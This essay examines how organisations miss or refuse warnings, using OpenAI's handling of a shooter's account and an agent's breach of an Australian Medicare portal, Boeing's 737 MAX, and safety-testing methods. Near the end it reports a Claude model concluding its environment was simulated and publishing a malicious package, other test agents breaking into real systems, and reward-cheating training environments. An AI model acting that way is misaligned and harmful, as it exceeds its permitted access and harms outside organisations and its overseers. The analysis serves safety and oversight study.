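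OpenAI's policy at the time required it to alert the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had considered alerting the police about the suspect but had not identified credible or imminent planning (reported in The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*). About a dozen employees had debated the case, and some had urged managers to warn the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

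British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, goes further, alleging that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders declined to make one. No court has tested that allegation. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI has refused to show officials the conversations. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how credible the danger looked in June 2025.

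The word "imminent" is easier to judge. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that it was not imminent. Imminence matters when deciding whether there is time to gather more evidence. It is a poor test of whether to act at all, particularly for a company that is about to ban the user and so lose sight of what they write next. (The shooter in fact opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the name.)

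The stopping rule gives a rough idea of a better threshold. If a needless police visit harms the person visited by the equivalent of $100,000, and each of the eight deaths is valued at $13 million, close to the figure US transport regulators use, the threshold would be $100,000 divided by $104 million, or about 0.1%. If a visit would prevent only one such attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%. One in ten is a plausible guess here, since the police had already had contact with the shooter over mental health.

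Even at a 1% threshold, the police would visit 99 people who were never going to attack anyone for each person who was. OpenAI gave privacy and the distress of an unannounced visit as its reasons for caution, and both are real harms to users, whereas pausing an experiment mostly burdens OpenAI itself. This is a good reason to require more evidence for a referral than for a pause, but it doesn't justify requiring evidence that an attack is imminent.

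Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about changes to the company's approach. Reviewers now recognised that a user could be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria, and promised a direct contact with Canadian police. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said OpenAI would recheck cases it had flagged earlier, but that the company did not specifically confirm this when asked.

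The new criteria relax the evidence requirements for reviewers but keep the old standard. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still described the test as an "imminent and credible risk". A reviewer who found a credible threat but no sign of when it would be carried out could therefore hesitate.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now refers more cases or what share of its referrals concern a real danger. The company plans to publish a first report on the subject in early 2027. The most useful numbers would be how many accounts reviewers escalated, how many of those the company referred,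 and what the police found.

### The late notice to Australia

An organisation that chooses to warn an outsider still has to decide when and how to do it, and whom to tell. On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent read public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

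Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, the team emailed an address where Services Australia accepts security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

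OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach, which it had failed to detect for up to 55 of those days. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, but OpenAI could have sent an early message saying that an agent appeared to have entered the server and that it was still working out what the agent had done.

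The email was fairly specific. It explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal files and had created a test file. But it called this a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of messages to that address. Technical staff routinely check and repair vulnerabilities, but a minister would want to hear the same day about an intrusion by a foreign company's AI. As at General Motors, the label helped determine who dealt with the problem and how quickly.

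Services Australia shares some of the blame. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). A real warning is easy to miss among hoaxes, just as it is among a monitor's false alarms. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by telephoning the agency's head of security or Australia's national cyber security agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told the prime minister that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

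Six days after the email, OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The framework's targets of 6 and 12 business days cover only the simpler cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that OpenAI set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outsider. OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice of these "as soon as possible". The cases most likely to have harmed somebody outside the company therefore have no deadline. Complex cases take longer to investigate, which justifies a later final report, but OpenAI could still commit to telling the victim within a few days.

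### What the law requires

Several governments now set such deadlines for companies that develop the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadlines in days.

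| Place | What the company must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
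| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These laws would probably not have changed what happened in either of OpenAI's cases. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by losing control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither a user describing a shooting nor an agent reading statistics on a government server fits that definition. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer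 to the Medicare case, but the agent was an internal model and the server was in Australia. Most of these reports also go to a regulator, which may not be the organisation that needs to act. California's 24-hour report is an exception, because the company must send it to an appropriate authority, which can be the police.

How strict these deadlines are also depends on which event starts the clock. California's 15 days run from discovery, and New York's 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred. A company could spend four weeks validating the facts, as OpenAI did, and argue that the clock had not started. An organisation that sets its own deadline can prevent this by starting the clock when somebody first records a good reason to suspect an incident. For the Medicare breach, that would have been 12 August at the latest. With a 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have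 heard by 15 August, almost four weeks before the email arrived.

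## Telling misunderstanding from a decision not to act

Deadlines and named decision holders help people who want to act on a warning but are slow, or unsure whose job it is. They help much less when a leader has understood the warning and would rather carry on. Critics of the idea of sensemaking loss think the leader has usually understood, and that "communication failure" is a euphemism for the decision not to act.

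### The objection from power

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument about Challenger in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984. He rejected Diane Vaughan's explanation that NASA had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal. He thought managers had used their power to overrule engineers, and that talk of culture hid this.

On this view, an investigator should ask who gains from a risky activity, who bears the risk and who can overrule whom. Executives benefit when a product ships on time, while passengers or neighbours bear most of the danger. An executive may therefore fully understand a warning and still reject it. Blaming communication afterwards suits the people in charge, because nobody in particular is accused and the organisation runs a training course instead of changing who decides.

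Some people who have worked at AI companies say much the same. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, says that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If he is right, explaining the risks better might change what OpenAI does but would hardly affect Anthropic. These are one man's impressions, though two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of his account.

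### How interests affect understanding

The main reply to Perrow is that people's interests also influence what they notice and how they interpret it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them negotiate a settlement for real money. When students knew their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same file and incentives. Students who already knew their side made more self-serving predictions of what a judge would award, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

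People also avoid finding things out. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves without telling them whether taking the $6 would leave a stranger worse off. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not.

These results show that misunderstanding can be both sincere and self-interested. They do not fully answer Perrow, because a clearer memo will not help a leader who prefers not to know. NASA's managers may have preferred not to know when they cancelled the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing. An investigator needs to know whether a better explanation would have changed the decision.

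### Four tests

| Question | Suggests misunderstanding | Suggests refusal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the decision holder restate the warning? | They leave out the consequence or get it wrong | They state the danger and the request correctly | Someone who avoided finding out will also fail |
| Did anyone record a reason for not acting? | The reason answers a different concern | The reason accepts the danger and says what outweighs it | People who expect a lawsuit choose their words carefully |
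| Did they discuss the cost of acting? | They never got that far | They weighed the cost against the harm | They may have discussed only the cost |
| Did the answer change when somebody explained the stakes? | Yes | No | An accident or a news story also changes what the leader stands to lose |

A leader may also restate a warning accurately but honestly think it is wrong. That leader has decided not to act, but has not put money before safety. The recorded reason for the decision is the best evidence that the disagreement was honest, particularly if it cites facts that others can check.

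The last test is most informative if somebody explains the stakes before anything has gone wrong. If a leader then changes course, they have probably learned something from the explanation, since nothing else has changed.

### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

In June 2018, Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, was falling behind on 737 production. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there and a retired naval officer, emailed the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, on 9 June. Pierson later testified that he had bypassed several levels of management because the matter was urgent.

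The email appears in *Captain Edward F. Pierson* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), a collection of his correspondence. Pierson wrote that 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory. Exhausted employees under schedule pressure were skipping or botching steps, he warned, and might be building hazards into the planes. He said that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing. He asked Campbell to remind everyone that quality and safety mattered more than deliveries, and to shut down the production line while workers finished the planes outside.

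Campbell replied the next morning. He praised Pierson's insight, wrote that "safety and quality is number one", and promised to raise it at that day's meeting. He agreed that people should not come to work tired, but did not mention shutting down the line or hazards in the planes. On its own, this reply suggests that he thought the email was about tired workers and the factory's priorities.

The two men met on 18 July. According to Pierson, he recommended stopping the line and Campbell told him "we can't do that". Pierson answered that the military had shut down larger operations for less, and Campbell said the military "isn't a profit making organization". If his account is accurate, Campbell understood the request and refused it because of the cost.

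But Pierson wrote that account in February 2019, after a 737 MAX had crashed. His email to Campbell the day after the meeting doesn't mention a shutdown. In it, he thanks Campbell for being willing to limit overtime and agreeing to have engineers analyse recent defects, in case Boeing needed to alert its customers. So Campbell had apparently understood by July that the planes might have defects, and had agreed to cheaper measures than the one Pierson wanted most. Refusal explains this better than misunderstanding does, although the evidence for what Campbell said about profit comes only from Pierson. Pierson didn't know whether Campbell carried out the cheaper measures.

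Pierson retired in August. On 29 October, a new Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and spoke twice with its lawyers, asking for a team to examine production data and interview factory workers. On 14 February 2019, one of the lawyers replied that senior leaders had reviewed his concerns in detail, and that the company's production data, inspections and service records suggested no hidden quality or safety problems.

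The lawyer rejected the warning on the evidence, not on cost, and other people could have checked that answer. Pierson objected that the leaders reviewing the factory had been responsible for it. He wrote to the board five days later. On 10 March, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

The crashes don't prove that Pierson was right about the factory. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Mechanics had fitted the Lion Air plane's faulty sensor, which was second-hand, the day before it crashed. Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure in the other crash on electrical faults dating from production, but the US NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Stopping the line in 2018 might have delayed both planes, but it would not have corrected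 the software. An accident in January 2024 was closer to what Pierson had feared. A panel blew off a newer 737 MAX in flight because workers at Renton had left out four bolts.

### The regulator's estimate

On 3 December 2018, US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, more than 15 further 737 MAX planes could crash over the fleet's life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the planes keep flying. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, calls this gambling with the public's safety. The FAA said it had used the estimate to validate its emergency directive to pilots, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

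An official who believed the estimate could have kept the planes flying without knowingly accepting 15 crashes. The estimate covered 4,800 planes over 30 years, or one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and about 350 planes flying for the seven months until then would add up to roughly 200 plane-years. The estimate therefore implied about a 2% chance of another crash before the fix. If each death is valued at $13 million, as in the Tumbler Ridge example, the expected loss was about $50 million, probably far less than the cost of grounding the fleet.

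The estimate itself was much too reassuring. FAA staff had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. Yet the Lion Air plane crashed after the fleet had flown at most 340 plane-years (about 240 planes over 17 months). At that rate, the chance of another crash before July was over 40%. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, and the FAA had since reminded pilots of the correct procedure. Even so, somebody should have questioned an assumption that implied a rate at least 28 times lower than the one observed.

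The directive to pilots did not mention MCAS because FAA officials thought the unfamiliar name would confuse them. Boeing had also kept relevant information to itself. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, long enough to lose a real plane. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

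Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, so he probably could not have restated it. But he said the FAA had let the planes fly because pilots were part of the system and the agency relied on them to respond. The FAA would not tell the committee which other officials had known of the estimate, and it withheld internal messages about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials discussed the cost of grounding the planes. The agency grounded them three days after the second crash.

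Misunderstanding explains the FAA's decision better than it explains Campbell's. In February 2019, FAA officials were still describing the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off", which suggests that they believed it was. The committee's staff think the agency had grown too close to Boeing. Both explanations could be true, since officials who work closely with a manufacturer may be more willing to accept an assumption that avoids grounding its aircraft.

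### The emails at OpenAI

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the version in DT Next, the employees worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The two employees said the company added no security protocols.

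This looks more like refusal than anything in OpenAI's account of the signals from May to July, because the executives gave the schedule as their reason. But the newspaper paraphrases the emails without quoting them and does not name the senders or the executives. Its report does not make clear whether the executives knew what poor monitoring might lead to, what the employees had asked for, or whether they had predicted anything like a break-in. It is also unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the breach, since on-call staff found the agents' message board two weeks beforehand and let the test continue.

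According to the headline, OpenAI ignored the employees, but executives did answer them. The reported answer addresses the drawbacks of a delay but not the harm it might prevent. An executive who wrote "I know an agent could get out and attack another company, but we can't miss the date" would have understood the danger and refused to delay. One who wrote "The sandbox will hold, so extra monitoring can wait" would have misjudged the danger. Either message could fairly be summarised as saying that testing had to move fast.

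OpenAI responded differently after the breach. By the end of September it had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. This may be because executives had come to understand the danger, or because ignoring such concerns had become more damaging to OpenAI.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published comments, he did not dispute the exchange of emails.

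The Indian Express reports that, according to five people, staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and some had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. If leaders heard the same concern explained for years and did little, it becomes more likely that they understood it and chose not to act. However, many of the complaints were about spies and leaks rather than the monitoring of tests. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

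### Why warnings from junior staff and outsiders count for less

Many warnings never reach a decision-maker because people keep quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 34 remembered feeling unable to raise a concern with a boss at least once. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, cite a November 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

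Amy Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe if its members believe they can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without anyone punishing or humiliating them. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, members of safer teams talked more openly about errors and asked for more help, and teams that did so performed better. The study does not establish what caused what, since people may also feel safer in a team that is doing well.

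Speaking up doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Ethan Burris (2012) reported a field study and two experiments on how managers respond to employees who do. Managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less likely to back their ideas. They also tended to see the challengers as less loyal and more threatening. A request to stop work is an especially strong challenge to existing practice.

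Status affects who gets credit for speaking up. In a study of 693 credit union employees, Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015) found that supervisors gave more recognition to full-time staff, members of the ethnic majority and those with better connections at work than to others who reported speaking up equally often. Power also makes people less receptive. A study by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) found that more powerful people were more confident in their own judgement, took less advice and were less accurate as a result.

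Some discounting of warnings is sensible, because junior staff may lack the wider picture and many outsiders who report a security flaw have found nothing important. But rank is a poor guide to what someone has seen for themselves. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. According to DT Next, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another outside researcher's report of a serious flaw made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. It is a bad sign when a warning gets attention only because its sender knows the right people, even if the company then fixes the flaw quickly.

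### Matching the remedy to the cause

Clearer communication is the right remedy for misunderstanding. The FAA's estimate might have led to a different decision if its first line had said that the chance of another crash by July was 2%, assuming 99 in 100 pilots responded correctly. A reader could then have asked why that assumption was believed.

If a leader understands a warning and refuses to act, someone else needs the authority to stop the work. Pierson had to ask the man responsible for delivering the planes to stop the line. A safety officer who could stop the line and whose pay did not depend on deliveries would have had less reason to refuse. The FAA was legally independent of Boeing and still let the planes fly, so an independent authority also needs its own information and staff who can challenge the company's assumptions.

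Employees need protection if they take a warning their organisation has refused to act on to such an authority. Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal, and that retaliation is very hard to prove.

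OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees around the start of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove why an organisation acted. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's remaining staff probably can't either. The dismissals could therefore discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

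California's frontier AI law partly solves both problems. It protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But the danger must meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which would exclude many useful warnings.

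The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger. Its sponsor tried to speed it through the Senate in September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

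Liability makes a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only $244 million of this was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The charge did not cover Boeing's refusal of Pierson's request.

Fear of liability can also make misunderstanding worse. In 2008, General Motors taught employees to avoid 69 words, including "defect", "safety" and "Challenger", when writing about problems with its cars. A law that punishes leaders only for dangers they knew about gives them a reason not to find out. Requiring leaders to answer serious warnings in writing, with a reason for their decision, would make it harder for them to claim ignorance and leave evidence for the tests above.

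### Rejected warnings that were wrong

These remedies should allow for the possibility that the person giving a warning is wrong. If managers turn down 100 requests to stop work and an accident follows one of them, investigators will study that one and may never see the other 99. Accident histories therefore make rejecting a warning look much more foolish than it usually is. They also leave out how much work would have been lost by stopping for all the warnings that came to nothing.

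In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, from starting because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had already asked physicists to review such dangers. The physicists described the feared disasters accurately and replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions of at least the same energy on Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. The court dismissed the case, and CERN started the machine. CERN had many reasons to want the collider to start, but it published an argument that physicists with no stake in the project could check.

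## Testing whether an organisation can act on warnings

Accident investigations show how an organisation failed to understand or act on a warning, but only after the harm is done. Someone assessing an organisation before an accident can check whether it does what other organisations have done to run dangerous operations safely.

### What high-reliability organisations do

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that had far fewer serious accidents than their work seemed likely to cause. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Researchers now call such organisations high-reliability organisations.

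Jets land in quick succession on an aircraft carrier's short, crowded deck, and many of the crew are barely out of school. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking anyone, and had a duty to if something looked wrong. Officers often publicly praised sailors who were right to stop operations, and did not punish those who did so by mistake. In a case from the carrier Carl Vinson that Weick and others retell, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony.

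The person who noticed that problem could also stop the work, so the warning had few people to go through. Bert Dunn's memo about the reactor pumps, by contrast, had to pass through two other departments and never reached the operators.

La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) found that people in these organisations followed rank and procedure in quiet periods. When the pace of work rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, then returned to the hierarchy when the pace fell. Similarly, when an air traffic controller had too many planes to handle, colleagues came over to watch the screen for anything the controller might miss.

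Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The last column below is a suggestion for how an assessor could check each one.

| Principle | What people do | What an assessor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as possible signs of a larger fault | Reports of events that did no harm, and what changed after them |
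| Reluctance to simplify | Hesitate to give a new event a familiar label | Alerts that somebody later reclassified, and who had the power to do it |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep up with what is happening on the front line | Whether leaders can describe this week's anomalies |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain errors they failed to prevent | Drills, and staff with time to deal with surprises |
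| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Stops that junior staff ordered, and how managers treated them afterwards |

The best quantitative evidence comes from hospitals. Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) wrote nine survey questions based on the principles, asking nurses, for example, how far colleagues discussed mistakes and ways to learn from them. They surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 hospitals. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. In a second study, of 78 units, the link between higher scores and fewer medication errors was stronger where nurses trusted their manager or the unit used standard care plans.

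Nurses who talk freely about mistakes probably report more of them, which would make the real link between the practices and fewer errors stronger than the one Vogus and Sutcliffe measured. But a unit that has had few errors for years may come to rate its own habits highly, and a survey taken six months before the errors can't rule that out. Only a trial in which some units adopt the practices and others don't would settle whether they prevent errors.

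### What the critics say

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described their practices. They didn't compare them with organisations that had bad records, some of which may also have praised junior staff for speaking up. The studies are therefore a good source of practices to try, but they can't show which practices made the organisations safe.

It is also unclear which organisations count as highly reliable. In 1990 Roberts proposed using the term for any organisation that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and didn't. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT objected that almost any hazardous industry would qualify. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would do so even if it crashed one plane every year. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2007) traced how the definition had since shifted from an organisation's accident record towards how it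 works. That makes the argument for the five principles circular, because an organisation that qualifies by following them can't be evidence that they work.

Leveson and colleagues (2009) added that reliability and safety are different. The software that later crashed two 737 MAX planes reliably did what Boeing had designed it to do when a sensor gave a high reading. Leveson and colleagues also argued that aircraft carriers and air traffic control use stable technology that people have had decades to understand, and that a carrier in peacetime loses little by sending its planes elsewhere for an hour.

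The most serious difficulty in applying the research to AI laboratories is how quickly their technology changes. An aircraft carrier replaces most of its crew within a few years, but new sailors train for much the same landings as the old ones. A laboratory replaces its models every few months, so experience with the last one may mislead. It also loses more by stopping work, at least in its leaders' view. The right to stop work may still carry over to laboratories, since it doesn't depend on knowing the technology well. Deference to expertise is harder to apply when nobody is yet an expert on the new model.

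### Sending test warnings

An assessor can test whether an organisation acts on warnings by sending in realistic ones and following each until somebody acts on it or it goes no further. Airport security tests, in which people carry fake weapons through screening, measure only the earlier stage of whether staff notice a danger. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

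The assessor bases the warnings on near misses at this organisation or accidents at similar ones, and has ordinary colleagues send them through the usual channels. The wording should vary as it does in real life, from a full account with a deadline to a remark that something seems slightly off. Before each warning goes out, the assessor writes down what it means, who should decide and by when, and which actions would be right. Otherwise the judges will be tempted to approve whatever the staff did.

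Some of the messages should describe harmless events that look odd, because otherwise an organisation that halted everything would get full marks. One senior person outside the tested teams has to know about the exercise so they can call it off in a real emergency, and the assessor has to intercept any order that would shut down something expensive.

Understanding is hard to measure because asking people to restate a warning also helps them understand it. The assessor can ask people to restate a random half of the warnings and check whether they act on those more often. If they do, the test overstates how well the organisation normally performs, but the assessor has also learned that restating warnings helps the organisation act on them.

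In an invented example, an AI laboratory receives 20 such warnings that call for action, and the assessor asks for a restatement of each one.

| Stage | Warnings left | Share of those left at the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 20 | – |
| Acknowledged | 19 | 95% |
| Correctly restated | 14 | 74% |
| Reached a decision holder in time | 9 | 64% |
| Led to the right action | 7 | 78% |

The laboratory lost five warnings because responders misunderstood them and another five because people who understood them did not get them to a decision holder in time. The second loss is proportionally larger (36% against 26%) because fewer warnings had reached that stage. A laboratory that tracked only acknowledgements would think it was doing very well.

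With so few warnings, though, the assessor can't be confident which stage is worse. The 95% interval is about 51% to 88% for the share of warnings correctly restated, and about 39% to 84% for the share of those that then reached a decision holder. The assessor would learn more by asking what stopped the five people who understood a warning but didn't get it to a decision holder. If four of them didn't know whom to call, the organisation could easily fix that by telling people whom to call.

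Of the 20 warnings, 7 (35%) led to the right action, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 57%. If the laboratory made changes and got 12 out of 20 the next time, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in five even if the changes had no effect. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take roughly 90 warnings, nearly two a week for a year, and staff would soon recognise them as tests. A small test is useful for finding faults, but it is a poor way to rank organisations or prove that one has improved.

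The interval also assumes that the warnings are independent and typical of real ones. If six of the 20 went to the same exhausted engineer, the test provides less information than 20 independent warnings would.

### How staff beat the test, and what it misses

Staff can beat a test most easily when they know it is coming. In April 2006, airport officials received an email from the US Transportation Security Administration about possible covert security tests, which described two of the people who might be carrying them out. Even without advance notice, laboratory staff could recognise test messages if they always arrived on the same day of the week or were better written than usual.

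People also adapt to what the assessor counts. If managers reward quick acknowledgements, staff will acknowledge messages before reading them. If only the final action counts, staff may escalate everything during the weeks when they expect a test. The harmless messages reveal this over-escalation, provided the assessor reports unnecessary stops as well as missed warnings. Punishing individuals who fail gives staff a reason to tell each other about the test, so the results should go to the team and the people who designed its procedures. OpenAI could use the same method to check its 30-minute rule for pausing activities, as long as on-call staff couldn't tell a planted alert from a real one.

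A planted warning is also a poor imitation of the real warnings that are hardest to act on. The assessor can only write about dangers that somebody has imagined, and a single message can't reproduce the years in which NASA grew used to damaged seals. Because the assessor supplies the sender, the test misses warnings that employees would be too frightened to give. If the assessor steps in before a launch slips or a project loses money, the decision holder is under little pressure. An organisation might pass every test and still refuse a request like Ed Pierson's to stop the production line.

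Frequent testing can make staff less likely to act on real warnings, since somebody who has fallen for three fake ones may assume the next is fake too. Staff should know that tests happen and that they must treat every warning as real, and the assessor should tell them soon after each test which warnings were planted.

### Searching old records

An organisation's records may contain warnings it has missed. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic's staff took it as a warning about their own tests. On 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they stopped all cybersecurity tests and started searching the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day they had found three incidents.

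In each incident, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the model was looking for a hidden piece of data. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew about the connection. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

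Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. The evidence had been in the transcripts for months, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. Staff mostly ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. Strictly speaking, this was a failure to notice the warnings rather than to understand them.

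The same post describes a clearer case of sensemaking loss. Automated monitors flagged training environments for faults such as letting a model earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Looking up dismissed flags that later proved correct is probably the most direct way to find misunderstood warnings in old records, especially if reviewers had to write down a reason for each dismissal.

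Anthropic's July search missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Staff had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts so that they could disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic found the missed tests in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, although the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

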